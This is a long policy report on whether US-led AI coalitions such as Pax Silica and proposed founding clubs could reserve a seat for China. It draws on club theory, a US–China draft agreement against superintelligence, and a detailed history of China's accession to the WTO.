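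Climate damage in Nordhaus's model also rises steadily with emissions, so a club helps even when some countries stay out. Some AI dangers may be different, because if a single uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe, caution by most developers would offer little protection from the others. Nordhaus does not model a catastrophic threshold, and notes that one would raise different problems for designing a club.

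### How a club can make outsiders worse off

Most outsiders do quite well in Nordhaus's model. If the carbon price is modest and the tariff is not too high, even countries that refuse to join prefer the club to no club, because they benefit from the members' emission cuts. The political scientist Lloyd Gruber wrote about less fortunate outsiders, and argued in *Ruling the World* (2000) that a state can join an organisation voluntarily and still end up worse off than before the organisation existed.

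According to Cafruny's (2001) review of *Ruling the World*, Gruber argues that the leading theories of international relations wrongly assume that cooperation benefits everyone who signs up. His cases are the North American Free Trade Agreement and European monetary cooperation. He argues that the founders have "go-it-alone power", meaning that they gain from the organisation whether or not the others join. By going ahead, they take away the others' option of carrying on as before. Gruber's later chapter on European money, *Power Politics and the Institutionalization of International Relations* (2005), argues that participants who can do this have disproportionate influence over the outcome.

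The invented numbers below show how this works. Higher numbers are better.

| Outcome | China | Founders |
|---|---|---|
| No club | 10 | 10 |
| Club without China, and no rival | 4 | 12 |
| China joins on the founders' terms | 7 | 14 |
| China stays out and builds a rival | 8 | 9 |
| China joins on better terms | 9 | 12 |

Suppose China cannot build a rival. The founders go ahead, since the club is worth 12 to them even without China. China can no longer get the 10 it had before the founders acted. It now gets 4 if it stays out and 7 if it joins, so it joins and ends up three points worse off.

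A rival body would change this. China would get 7 from joining and 8 from staying out, so it would stay out. The founders would end up with 9, less than if they had never started. They could still bring China in by conceding between one and five points, which would leave both sides better off than a contest between rival bodies. With a concession of two points, for example, China would have 9 and the founders 12. China would then be joining on terms it had helped to set, but if the founders conceded less than three points, it would still be worse off than before the club existed.

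The real numbers are unknown, but the example shows that the outcome depends on how much the founders gain without China, which varies with the club's purpose. A joint project that developed AGI before anyone else might benefit its members greatly whatever China did. If the members instead limited their own training while China carried on, the club might be worth less than 10 to them, in which case they would have no go-it-alone power.

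The founders would also have to judge how good a rival club China could build. China has strong models and an organisation of its own, although it lacks the most advanced chips. Heavier penalties for staying out would put more pressure on countries to join, but they would also give China and other excluded countries more reason to invest in a rival. If the club only published voluntary standards, those countries would have little reason to invest in a rival, but China would also have little reason to join.

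Political scientists use *balancing* to mean states combining or building up their strength against a leading power. In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance praised Gruber for new insights into why states join institutions when balancing would seem the better choice, but rejected his explanation of why balancing had declined. A founding club for AI would be risky if it relied on that decline continuing, because China, which the United States and its allies would be trying to recruit, is the country best placed to balance against them.

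### What could go wrong while China waits

Ho and colleagues warn that aligned countries may find it easier to make decisions in a club but harder to enlist others later. They do not explain why, but several reasons seem likely. The founders will write rules that suit their own laws and companies, and will get used to privileges that they would have to share with China. China will have spent money on alternatives, and its leaders may have told the public that the club is a tool of containment.

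Useful rules can spread beyond an organisation's members. Ho and colleagues note that many states follow the standards of the Financial Action Task Force without being full members, because they think it serves their interests. Chinese developers might likewise adopt a Western testing standard, for example to sell to customers who ask for it. They are less likely to adopt rules that would stop them building something, but for ordinary product safety, China might not need a seat.

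The founders' rules may also be hard to change. Once nine governments have settled a treaty, each may be reluctant to reopen it for a rival's benefit. They could reduce this problem by making the first treaty temporary, as MacAskill proposes, or by listing in advance the clauses they would renegotiate when China applied. But either step would give up some of the permanence that makes founding early attractive, and companies would be slower to invest under rules that might soon change.

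Admitting China might itself turn the United States against the organisation. *The Cooptation Dilemma* (Heinkelmann-Wild, Kruck and Zangl, 2024) examines why Washington now contests the inclusive institutions it set up to stabilise the international order it led. It argues that a leading power that maintains its order by including others has to trade off inclusion against control, and that this can eventually lead it to contest the institutions it created and move to more exclusive ones. For an AI club, entry terms generous enough to attract China might, some years later, also give American politicians a reason to leave.

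The most serious objection is that China may speed up while it waits. Its leaders might expect stronger models to get them better terms, or might fear that the club's members would use their lead against China. Supporters of a club can reply, with some force, that China is already racing and that the chip controls at least slow it down. But the offer of a seat conditional on restraint would have to outweigh both motives, and an offer without stated terms is unlikely to do that.

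Waiting also makes a later agreement harder to check. Scher and colleagues think that large secret government AI facilities probably do not exist today, but that governments may build them as they realize what is at stake. Inspectors would have to find the chips that China had acquired while outside the coalition, as well as those the founders had acquired, and each side would suspect the other of hiding some. If a developer had trained a dangerous model in the meantime, members would need to control its use as well as further training, which would require more intrusive inspection.

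### Starting with Washington and Beijing

Scher and colleagues would instead start with China. Their November 2025 draft agreement would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone developing artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The two countries would be the initial members of the Executive Council governing the agreement and could add others, probably states with significant power or particular leverage over AI development. Scher and colleagues want changes to the agreement to keep requiring only a few governments' approval, so that the coalition can respond quickly.

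The coalition would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Governments would also ban research that moves AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would start with continuous physical access to the chips. The United States and China could each carry out their own checks, so neither would have to rely on the other's word or on a neutral agency.

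These limits are far stricter than those in the Western plans. The training ceiling is a thousandth of the one in Forethought's draft treaty. It is also below the training compute that Scher and colleagues give for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24 FLOP). Companies in both countries would have to stop making models they already know how to make.

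This is still a founding club, but the outsiders are now countries such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, which would be invited to accept rules that Washington and Beijing had negotiated without them. Scher and colleagues propose attracting these countries with security and with access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and using economic sanctions where necessary. Under the draft, only parties to the agreement could own or operate chips and chip factories that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised.

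Gruber's argument works better here than for a Western club. The two countries have most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so an outsider would have no other AI superpower to turn to. But the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all matter to chip production, so they could demand seats on the council in return for their cooperation.

The main gain from including China at the start is that the agreement would cover the two leading developers. Scher and colleagues estimate that, without global enforcement, the next closest developer would take a couple of years to catch up, compared with six months for China if the United States paused alone. The founders would have more time to recruit everyone else, and China would be defending rules it had written.

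Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their agreement the world would give up useful AI capabilities, industry and financial markets would suffer, inspections might expose sensitive information, and the United States would surrender its technological lead. Centralised data centres and the tracking of researchers could help authoritarian governments, though Scher and colleagues think the present race carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule. The agreement also would not require Beijing to adopt safeguards against repression like those in Amodei's plan. With only two governments on the council, either could presumably block a change, so a quarrel over trade or Taiwan might paralyse the council.

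The draft also cannot begin until both governments want it, which is the problem that founding clubs are meant to avoid. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt. They expect that to change if leaders come to understand the danger, but this is as much a guess as MacAskill's presumption about Washington. In the meantime, they suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding stricter ones as political support grows. Bessent said the two governments had discussed incident warnings, which would be a modest step of that kind.

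Washington could pursue such measures while agreeing on common safety tests with its allies. Combining the two approaches would be harder once chips were involved, because the Western plans would keep advanced chips from China until it met the founders' conditions, whereas under Scher and colleagues' agreement China would help decide which other countries could have them.

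## Do today's US-led AI coalitions hold a seat for China?

Today's US-led AI coalitions do not hold a seat for China. The main one, Pax Silica, exists largely to make its members less dependent on Chinese suppliers, and its two offshoots are partnerships among "trusted" or "aligned" countries. The US government deals with China separately. The coalitions also do much less than the founding clubs that MacAskill and others propose. They don't limit frontier AI or inspect data centres, so even full membership would give China little say over how American companies build their models.

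| Grouping | Who is in it | Subject | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes, 2024 | Ten founding members | Methods for testing AI | Founding club without a reserved seat |
| Pax Silica, December 2025 | 25 signatories by August 2026 | Supply chains for AI and chips | Club against China |
| AI Opportunity Statement, June 2026 | 35 countries and regions | Investment and light regulation | Statement of shared aims, with no organisation to join |
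| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Ten Pax Silica members | Protecting technology and infrastructure | Inner circle of the club against China |
| US–China talks | The two governments | Warnings of AI incidents | Separate bilateral track |

### Who belongs to Pax Silica

The official text of the Pax Silica declaration, signed in Washington on 12 December 2025, lists seven signatories: the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Britain and Israel (Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit*, 2025). Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) and Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, list the same seven. News reports disagree about the founders. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* also names the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates as signatories,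 but its list probably includes governments that attended the summit without signing.

The Emirates and Qatar signed a month later. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs the initiative, welcomed both at a Washington think tank on 29 January and said he expected India to sign in February (transcript in Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica*, 2026). On 25 June the State Department announced nine more parties, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). The European Union signed the same day.

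ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. The figures match if Taiwan takes part without having signed, as it did at the launch.

Pax Silica's members need not be democracies. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (The National, 2026) lists Kazakhstan, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, while Bean notes that critics complain about the absence of Canada and Mexico. China's political system would therefore be less of an obstacle in Pax Silica than in Amodei's coalition. Taiwan's participation from the first day, which MacAskill's plan avoids, might be a bigger obstacle.

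### How a country gets in

The declaration has no accession clause, entry criteria or voting rule. In a treaty, that omission would give each member a legal veto over new entrants. But MDDI describes the declaration as non-binding, so the omission gives members no such veto, and applicants have no legal right to be considered.

The State Department holds talks with possible members and announces the ones that join. Helberg said in January that the United States was "involved in everything" and that the other members wanted it that way. Washington could invite China without amending anything. It could also keep China out indefinitely and never give a reason.

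Helberg said the United States did not simply take countries at their word but asked them to adopt "very specific, pretty strict standards" and safeguards. He did not list these requirements, but he wanted members to agree on which technologies were sensitive and which infrastructure was critical. He gave the example of waking up to find that a foreign military owned a partner's biggest port. An applicant would have to learn the details in private talks, and the State Department could change them for each applicant.

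The EU's entry shows how flexible the process can be. In January Helberg complained that Europe regulated too much and said that the two sides "deeply diverge" on software and AI, which he called the biggest obstacle to their working together on economic security. The EU signed five months later without giving up the AI Act, its main AI law. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the decision as a way to strengthen supply chains and cooperation among trusted partners. Washington was evidently willing to overlook a disagreement about AI rules when the two sides agreed about supply chains. China could not benefit from the same flexibility, because it and the United States disagree about supply chains themselves.

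### Could China qualify?

The declaration does not mention China. Its signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and find suppliers "committed to fair market practices". They also intend to act against *non-market practices*, trade officials' term for state support and other policies that distort competition. In particular, they would coordinate to protect private investment from overcapacity and dumping (selling goods abroad at unfairly low prices). They would also cooperate to keep sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control".

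Helberg was more direct about the target, saying that one country had long flooded the world market to push down prices whenever competitors appeared. He insisted that Pax Silica was "not a China strategy, it's an America strategy". But when a reporter remarked that he seemed to be avoiding China, he replied that at least half the conversation had been about it.

Whether this is a club against China depends on whether China could end its exclusion through its own actions. In principle, it could meet some of the declaration's aims by cutting subsidies, stopping dumping and better protecting foreign companies' intellectual property. Governments negotiate such changes in trade agreements, and inspectors or courts can check some of them.

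Helberg spoke of members setting "dependency caps" and lowering them over time. AsiaOne's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how China has used its near-monopolies on critical minerals to retaliate in the tariff war. If the caps applied to those minerals, China could satisfy the other members only by losing customers to them. Even if China ended every subsidy, they would still want to reduce its share of the supply.

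Membership would also not give China much influence over AI safety. The declaration covers frontier models only as one of several parts of the supply chain on which members might cooperate. It contains no safety standards and no provision that would let China check what an American company was training.

China would care more about another sentence, in which the signatories promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. This access would be valuable to China, which cannot buy the most advanced chips. But the text does not define a trusted partner, and the United States does not trust China, which is why it restricts chip sales there.

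The other benefits are uncertain even for existing members. The State Department said in March that it intended to allocate $250 million to a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish how much of that Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama, which would use cryptographic checks and AI to select shipments for closer inspection. This is the closest Pax Silica comes to the verification in Scher and colleagues' plan, but the system would check shipping records, not monitor AI training.

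Pax Silica includes no public statement that China is welcome. The declaration may still leave room for China, since it binds nobody, does not name an enemy and has already attracted governments on good terms with Beijing. A later US administration could keep the text and change its mind about whom to trust, but that would be a new policy, and China could not rely on it in advance.

### The AI Opportunity Statement

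A looser group signed a second text, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership, at the Pax Silica summit in June. Thirty-five countries and regions signed it, according to *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, sets out three priorities. The first is regulation that encourages innovation and investment. The second is cooperation between governments on energy, minerals, skilled workers and chips, possibly including joint exports of their AI technology. The third is to help private companies with venture capital, research partnerships, data centres and computing power. The signatories "aim", "plan" and "seek" to do these things, but do not commit to any of them.

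China could probably endorse much of this statement. China also wants investment, more computing power and exports, and the statement supports open-source models, which Chinese companies publish in large numbers. But the statement uses the word "trusted" six times, to describe partnerships, chips and AI models among other things, and doesn't specify who decides what is trusted. It also has no procedure for adding signatories.

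The statement creates no organisation, so there is no seat to reserve. It matters here mainly because the State Department later treated the signatures as a list of countries it could ask for loyalty.

### The letter telling partners to choose

In January Helberg had been open to admitting countries with ties to both the United States and China. A *Nikkei Asia* journalist asked him whether mineral-rich countries friendly with China, such as Kazakhstan, Vietnam and Mongolia, were too much "on the fence" to join. He answered "probably not", explaining that minerals were less sensitive than chipmaking and that the United States had to "meet people where they are". He also warned that a purity test would soon leave Washington without friends.

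Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June. It also joined WAICO, which China launched in July, and was the only country known to have joined both. In August Reuters saw a draft State Department letter addressed to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. It warned that signing the Pax Silica Declaration was incompatible with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not name China, but a US official told Reuters that its message was "you can't have it both ways".

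It is unclear whether the letter was sent. Reuters reported on the undated draft on 15 August but could not determine when the department intended to send it or whether officials might change it first. The department would not comment on what it called "purportedly leaked internal documents". The draft is good evidence of what officials were considering, but it does not show that Pax Silica has adopted an exclusivity rule.

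Such a rule would make a reserved seat for China almost impossible. Kazakhstan could comply by leaving WAICO, but China would have to leave an organisation it founded to give itself a larger role in AI governance. Few governments would do that to join a non-binding group run by their main rival.

Unlike the tariff in Nordhaus's climate club, the threat could also shrink the coalition, because Washington would push out countries that had already joined. By expelling Kazakhstan, the United States would lose a partner with large mineral reserves and might drive it closer to China. Helberg had made much the same argument in January for including such countries.

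### The November pact

The newest agreement is the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, signed on 15 November 2026. The State Department lists ten signatories, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026): the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The caption to a State Department photograph in Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) has the same ten names. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, gives nine, but that figure appeared on the day of the signing and may have missed a late addition.

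The ten signed at what the State Department called a "Founders Retreat", although only seven of them had founded Pax Silica. The other three were Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India, which Helberg had named in January as its newest or next members. Joining late did little to disadvantage them, since within a year they were helping to write the next set of commitments.

Those commitments go further than the original declaration. The ten governments agreed on a common framework for identifying what they need to protect. It covers sensitive technologies that could give hostile actors a military, intelligence or economic advantage, and infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications systems. They also proposed five working groups, on pro-innovation policies, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. The last group comes closest to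 AI safety, but the declaration's main concerns are theft, disruption and hostile control. Accounts of the declaration mention no limits on what members may build.

Bureaucracy Times notes that this text does not name China either. Beijing was not reassured. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, called the signatories an "exclusive small circle". That description is fair in China's case, because a government cannot easily join a group whose members meet to decide which technologies to keep from it.

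The pact also reverses the sequence that Downs and his co-authors recommend. Pax Silica first expanded to 25 signatories, and then ten of them went further without the rest. A later offer to China would therefore be less valuable than it might look, because the ten could still share their most sensitive plans only among themselves even if Washington admitted China to the wider group.

### The network of safety institutes

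The one grouping that deals mainly with the safety of AI models, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is older. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were the United States, Britain, the EU, France, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. China was not among them. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

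This is much closer to the founding clubs that researchers propose. A few governments began to develop shared methods for testing AI, which others might later adopt. Kenya's presence shows that a country did not need its own frontier developers to take part. Lehane thought a global body including China might begin there.

China would be easier to include here than in Pax Silica. Experts can compare ways of testing a model without handing over the model, and the members' work would still serve its purpose if China took part. But the founders did not reserve a place for China.

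### Dealing with Beijing directly

Washington has kept its talks with China outside all these groups. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on the AI incident-warning channel that Bessent had mentioned. China did not have to apply to anyone, accept rules written by others or give up chips or minerals.

The channel can operate alongside Pax Silica because it requires little of either side. Rivals have good reason to warn each other of an accident even while they compete. But the channel does not limit what either country trains, and it does not include America's allies.

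The Shenzhen summit in November showed how far apart the two tracks remain. Washington imposed new chip restrictions shortly before the summit, and Trump rejected global regulation of AI while there. In February, at a summit in India, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had already called for rejecting global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

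That position also makes it harder to found a club at all, with or without China. The founders would need to want common rules, but the United States, which nearly every proposal would put in charge, has so far used its coalitions to promote investment, exports and light regulation. Supporters of a reserved seat would have to persuade Washington to create the organisation before they could persuade it to let China in.

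The United States is due to host the G20 leaders' summit in Miami in mid-December. China is already a member, so if AI is on the agenda, China can take part without anyone's permission.

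## How did China negotiate its way into the WTO?

China joined the WTO in December 2001, more than fifteen years after asking to resume its place in the organisation's predecessor. It negotiated separately with each member that wanted concessions, and any concession it made to one applied to all. It also accepted trade rules that applied to no other member. Chinese leaders accepted these terms partly for secure access to the American market, and partly because some of them wanted the required reforms anyway.

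### The seat China had lost

The WTO's predecessor was the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty for lowering tariffs. China was one of its 23 founders, but it joined under the Nationalist government, which lost the civil war, fled to Taiwan in 1949 and withdrew from GATT the next year. According to *Enter the Dragon* (Bhala, 2000), the Communist government in Beijing considered the withdrawal void because the Nationalists no longer controlled the mainland. Even so, Beijing took almost no part in GATT for the next two decades.

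Beijing may have missed an easy chance to rejoin GATT in 1971, when it took over China's seat at the United Nations. Long Yongtu, later China's chief negotiator, said in a 2001 interview that the GATT secretariat had sent an invitation and that a letter from China's ambassador in Geneva would have been enough to accept it. O'Neill reported in *Inside the negotiating process* that Mao Zedong thought GATT was a club for the rich, and nobody replied. Long was looking back thirty years, and existing members might have raised objections that he did not mention. But GATT then covered much less than the WTO does, so China would have had fewer rules to accept.

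On 10 July 1986 China asked to resume its status as a GATT party, and on 4 March 1987 the GATT Council set up a working party to examine the request, according to the working party's report to the WTO. China chose the word "resume" deliberately, since a founder reclaiming its seat could argue that it did not owe the concessions a newcomer would make. The US trade representative's office instead writes in *Background Information on China's Accession to the World Trade Organization* that China "applied for admission". In practice, the members took much the same view and asked for concessions.

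### How the members set the price

The WTO's Article XII leaves the terms of entry open, as GATT's accession clause had done, and puts no limit on what members may ask for. Qin (2003), in *"WTO-Plus" Obligations and Their Implications for the World Trade Organization Legal System*, calls this a loophole, because it lets members write special rules for one country.

Roughly forty members asked China for separate talks on tariffs and market access. China also negotiated with the whole working party over the rules that would govern its trade, and these went into a protocol of accession, a treaty between China and the WTO. As USTR explains, the members then combined the most generous concessions from all the bilateral deals into one schedule that applies to all members.

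Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that China charges an 80% tariff on cars. Australia settles for 50%, Japan gets 40%, and the United States holds out until it gets 25%. China must then charge all three countries 25%. Australia therefore loses nothing by settling early, and the United States has no reason to settle for Australia's terms. China cannot win over one difficult member with a concession to that member alone, because all the others receive it too.

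Smaller members could therefore leave the hard bargaining to the United States. New Zealand announced in the autumn of 1997 that it was satisfied with China's terms. The European Union and Japan were willing to let China meet some conditions after it joined, and Bhala describes them as playing "good cop" to the American "bad cop". US officials worried that China would play the members off against one another. But a lenient deal with Japan did not bind the United States, and China needed the consent of both countries because new members were admitted by consensus.

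Delay also increased what China had to accept. While an applicant waits, the members may agree on new rules and then expect at least as much of the applicant. GATT's Uruguay Round, which ended in 1994, created the WTO and extended trade rules to services and intellectual property. China took part in those talks and signed the results, but it was still outside when the new rules took effect. Its protocol, in WTO's *Accession of the People's Republic of China* (2001), treated China as having joined in 1995 for any transition period that began with the WTO's creation, so China had lost most of that time by 2001.

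### The missed deadline

In 1989 the working party was close to drafting terms for China as a reforming socialist economy. Then the Chinese army crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square, and the rich members, led by the United States, let the talks stall. The talks resumed in the early 1990s, and in a 1992 agreement on market access, the United States promised to support China's bid.

China then set itself a deadline of 1 January 1995, the day the WTO would open, because it badly wanted to be a founding member. Raghavan (1994), a journalist in Geneva, reported that developing countries supported the idea, but that the United States opposed rushing and refused to treat China as a developing country. That status gives a country more time to cut tariffs and exempts it from some rules. *China Takes Tough Public Stand at GATT* (Raghavan, 1994) reports that later that July, Long listed some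 ten of the demands in the latest negotiating paper and declared them "not negotiable".

By December Long was complaining of "constantly moving targets", and gave foreign banks as an example. China had first offered to let them open in coastal areas. The other side, presumably the Americans, asked for Beijing and some important inland cities as well. When China offered Beijing and ten to twelve provincial capitals, they asked for the whole country. Long asked whether anyone really expected to set up banks in Inner Mongolia. Seven years later, China agreed to lift all geographical limits on foreign banks within five years of joining the WTO.

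China's bid to become a founding member of the WTO failed at a working party meeting on 20 December 1994. Gu Yongjiang, China's vice-minister for foreign trade, blamed "excessive demands" by a few members. He said that China would not withdraw its offers, but that it would not carry out what it had promised in the talks and would attend further meetings only if asked. *WTO Start-Off Without China, But Doors Not Closed* (Raghavan, 1994) reports that some GATT participants thought both sides had miscalculated. In their view, China had attached so much importance to founding status that other members expected it to give in under pressure, and those members had wrongly assumed it would accept any terms.

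Those participants saw no practical difference between a founder and a later member, and Bhala largely agrees. This view seems to understate the difference, because the protocol that China eventually signed contains many duties that no founder has. But China would not have avoided all of those duties by joining in time to be a founder. By December 1994, negotiators had already agreed on much of a special protocol for China, including provisions on publishing laws, state trading and price controls, and the Americans were already asking for a special safeguard against Chinese exports.

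On 7 December 1995 China applied under Article XII, and its working party became an ordinary WTO accession working party. The members had already met 20 times to discuss China and would meet another 18 times.

### More demands, more offers

Over the next three years the United States kept most of its old demands and added others. It wanted China to let foreign companies own distribution networks and invest without a Chinese partner. It also asked for wider access to banking and telecommunications, and for progress towards ending exports made with prison or child labour. It repeatedly said that China must join on "commercially meaningful terms".

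In December 1996, China dropped its demand for all the privileges of a developing country. It would instead negotiate transition periods for the industries that needed them. China also shortened the time it wanted to keep car quotas after joining, from fifteen years to twelve and then eight, and in the final deal it agreed to end them by 2005.

Some officials in Beijing doubted that joining the WTO was worthwhile. They pointed out that China already traded with nearly 200 countries, most or all of which charged it their normal tariffs. They also argued that a country of China's size would do better settling disputes with smaller countries one-on-one than before a WTO tribunal. The army feared foreign control of telecommunications, and state companies feared losing customers. One senior customs official called the bid a "sunken boat". Staying out was tolerable for China because it could go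 on trading without the WTO.

Supporters of membership still had the advantage, but their new offers did not satisfy Washington. The working party met on 24 July 1998 and did not meet again until 21 March 2000. In those twenty months, the two governments settled most of the terms between themselves.

### Zhu Rongji's offer

Premier Zhu Rongji arrived in the United States on 6 April 1999 offering much better terms than American companies had expected. China would cut its average industrial tariff to 9.44% and let foreigners own up to 49% of Chinese telecommunications companies, or 51% in paging and some internet services. It would also end a ban on wheat from the Pacific Northwest dating from the 1970s. Zhu said the talks had lasted 13 years, long enough to turn his hair white, according to the National Bureau of Asian Research.

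On 4 and 5 April, President Clinton's advisers had already split over the offer. The national security adviser, the secretary of state and the chief trade negotiator, Charlene Barshefsky, wanted to accept. The treasury secretary and two domestic advisers wanted guaranteed protections first, and feared that Congress would reject the deal. Clinton had recently survived an impeachment trial, and there were accusations that his party had taken illegal Chinese campaign money and that his administration had let China steal nuclear secrets. He turned the offer down. At the White House, Zhu said the remaining gap was small and the real problem was the "political atmosphere", Time reported.

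USTR then made things worse for Zhu by publishing a 17-page list of his concessions online without consulting the Chinese. Zhu had not cleared all of them with the ministries concerned. Some officials accused him of betraying the country, and one in an industrial ministry asked whether he was trying to bankrupt everyone. China denied having made some of the promises and withdrew or weakened others.

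On 7 May an American pilot on a NATO mission bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. China suspended the talks and demanded an apology, an explanation, compensation and the prosecution of those responsible. It received the first three, though it publicly rejected the explanation that the bombing was an accident. China and the United States agreed in September to resume talks. Barshefsky's team walked out of the Chinese trade ministry's offices on 12 November, according to China Daily, but the two sides signed a deal three days later.

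Clinton gained some things and lost others by waiting. Judging by Bhala's summaries of the two packages, the industrial tariff was nearly the same. China won an extra year to lower its tariff on cars and no longer had to let foreigners own a majority of its telecommunications companies. The United States obtained fixed periods, of 12 and 15 years, during which it could use special measures against Chinese exports. Before November, the negotiators had not agreed how long the special safeguard would last. These protections probably mattered more in Congress than slightly larger foreign stakes in Chinese telecommunications companies.

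### From the American deal to membership

The EU signed its bilateral deal in May 2000. Congress voted the same year to give China permanent normal tariffs once it joined. The working party had resumed its meetings but still had to turn the bilateral deals into one protocol for all members. Qin found that the final protocol copied the corresponding text of the November 1999 agreement almost word for word, so rules written by two governments came to apply between China and every other member.

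The last disputes took another year to settle. The United States and China resolved theirs in June 2001, according to USTR's *U.S. and China Reach Consensus on China's Accession to WTO* (2001), and the EU and China resolved theirs on 20 June. One disagreement, over the terms for foreign life insurers, lasted until the working party finished on 17 September. By then the legal documents were about 800 pages long, according to the EU (2001).

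Ministers approved China's terms of entry by consensus in Doha on 10 November 2001, Williams reported for Agence France-Presse. China signed the next day and became the WTO's 143rd member on 11 December.

Taiwan also had to wait. It had applied in 1990 and nearly finished negotiating by the end of 1994, but the GATT members had agreed to admit China first. Taiwanese officials therefore had good reason to want Beijing's talks to succeed.

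### Tariffs and services

USTR's summary lists the main tariff cuts. The first two rows cover the goods that mattered most to American exporters, and both starting rates are 1997 averages.

| Goods | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Priority industrial goods | 25% | 7% |
| Priority farm goods | 31% | 14% |
| Cars | 80–100% | 25% by July 2006 |
| Car parts | 23% | 9.5% by January 2006 |
| Wood | 18% | 5% |
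| Paper | 15–25% | 7.5% |

China also agreed to abolish tariffs on computers, semiconductors and other information technology by 2005. Its average tariff on industrial goods would fall from 24.6% in 1997 to 9.4% by 2005. The deal itself required only part of that cut, because China was already lowering tariffs while it negotiated. By Bhala's figures, the average had fallen to 16.7% by September 1999.

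The changes in services were probably harder for Chinese companies to absorb. Before accession, foreign banks could do business in Chinese currency only in two cities and only with foreign customers. China agreed to let them serve Chinese companies within two years of accession, and individuals anywhere in the country within five. It also agreed to let foreign companies import, export and distribute almost all goods within three years.

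### Rules for China alone

Countries joining the WTO normally had to lower their trade barriers. China also accepted *WTO-plus obligations*, which go beyond what the WTO's general agreements require. A few earlier entrants had accepted some too, but their accession protocols were at most two pages of standard text, with a few extra commitments in the working party's report. China's protocol had 11 pages of main text, nine annexes and 143 binding paragraphs from its working party's report.

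Some of these duties concerned how China governed itself. It had to translate every trade law and regulation, including local ones, into English, French or Spanish within 90 days of enforcing it. It also had to allow time for public comment on new trade measures, answer inquiries from any company or individual, usually within 30 days, and let anyone affected by an official trade decision appeal to a court. WTO agreements exempt other members from providing such appeals if doing so would conflict with their legal systems, but China did not get this exemption.

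Other promises concerned the core of China's economic system. China promised to let the market set prices, with listed exceptions such as salt, tobacco and medicines, and not to influence the commercial decisions of state-owned companies. Qin considers the pricing promise the most significant that China made. A country that already had a market economy could have kept this promise with little trouble, but for China it turned a domestic policy into a treaty obligation.

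The documents give no reason why China needed its own rules. Qin infers that the reasons were its size, other countries' fear of its exports and their interest in its market. She accepts that a socialist economy might need some extra rules, but many developing countries also had weak courts and unpublished regulations. In her view, rules aimed at one named member undermine the WTO's claim to treat members under a common law. To avoid setting a precedent, the other members recorded in the working party's report that the commitments were "solely those of China".

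### Dumping, safeguards and yearly reviews

Qin separates these duties from "WTO-minus" rules, which gave other members more freedom to restrict Chinese goods than anyone else's. The most important of these rules are in sections 15 and 16 of the protocol.

Section 15 deals with dumping, which investigators measure by comparing a product's export price with its normal value, usually its price at home. If the export price is lower, the importing country can charge an extra duty to cover the difference. But officials may distrust home prices in an economy where the state controls credit and raw materials. Section 15 let them disregard Chinese prices and costs unless producers could clearly show that their industry worked under market conditions.

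Suppose a Chinese factory sells a bicycle for $50 both at home and abroad. An ordinary comparison of the two prices shows no dumping. If investigators instead estimate a normal value of $70 from costs in India, they find dumping of $20 and can charge a duty of 40% on the export price. The duty depends heavily on which country they choose, and exporters complained that the choice was arbitrary. The permission to set aside Chinese prices this way was to expire 15 years after accession, in December 2016. China could end it sooner by proving under an importing country's own law that it was a market economy.

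Section 16 created a special safeguard, a temporary limit on imports that a country can impose even if the exporter has done nothing unfair. Under ordinary WTO rules, a country must show serious injury to its industry and normally has to restrict imports from everywhere. Under Section 16, a country needed to show only that rapidly rising imports from China were a significant cause of "material injury", or threatened to be, and it could restrict Chinese goods alone. It had to consult China first, but could act without China's agreement after 60 days.

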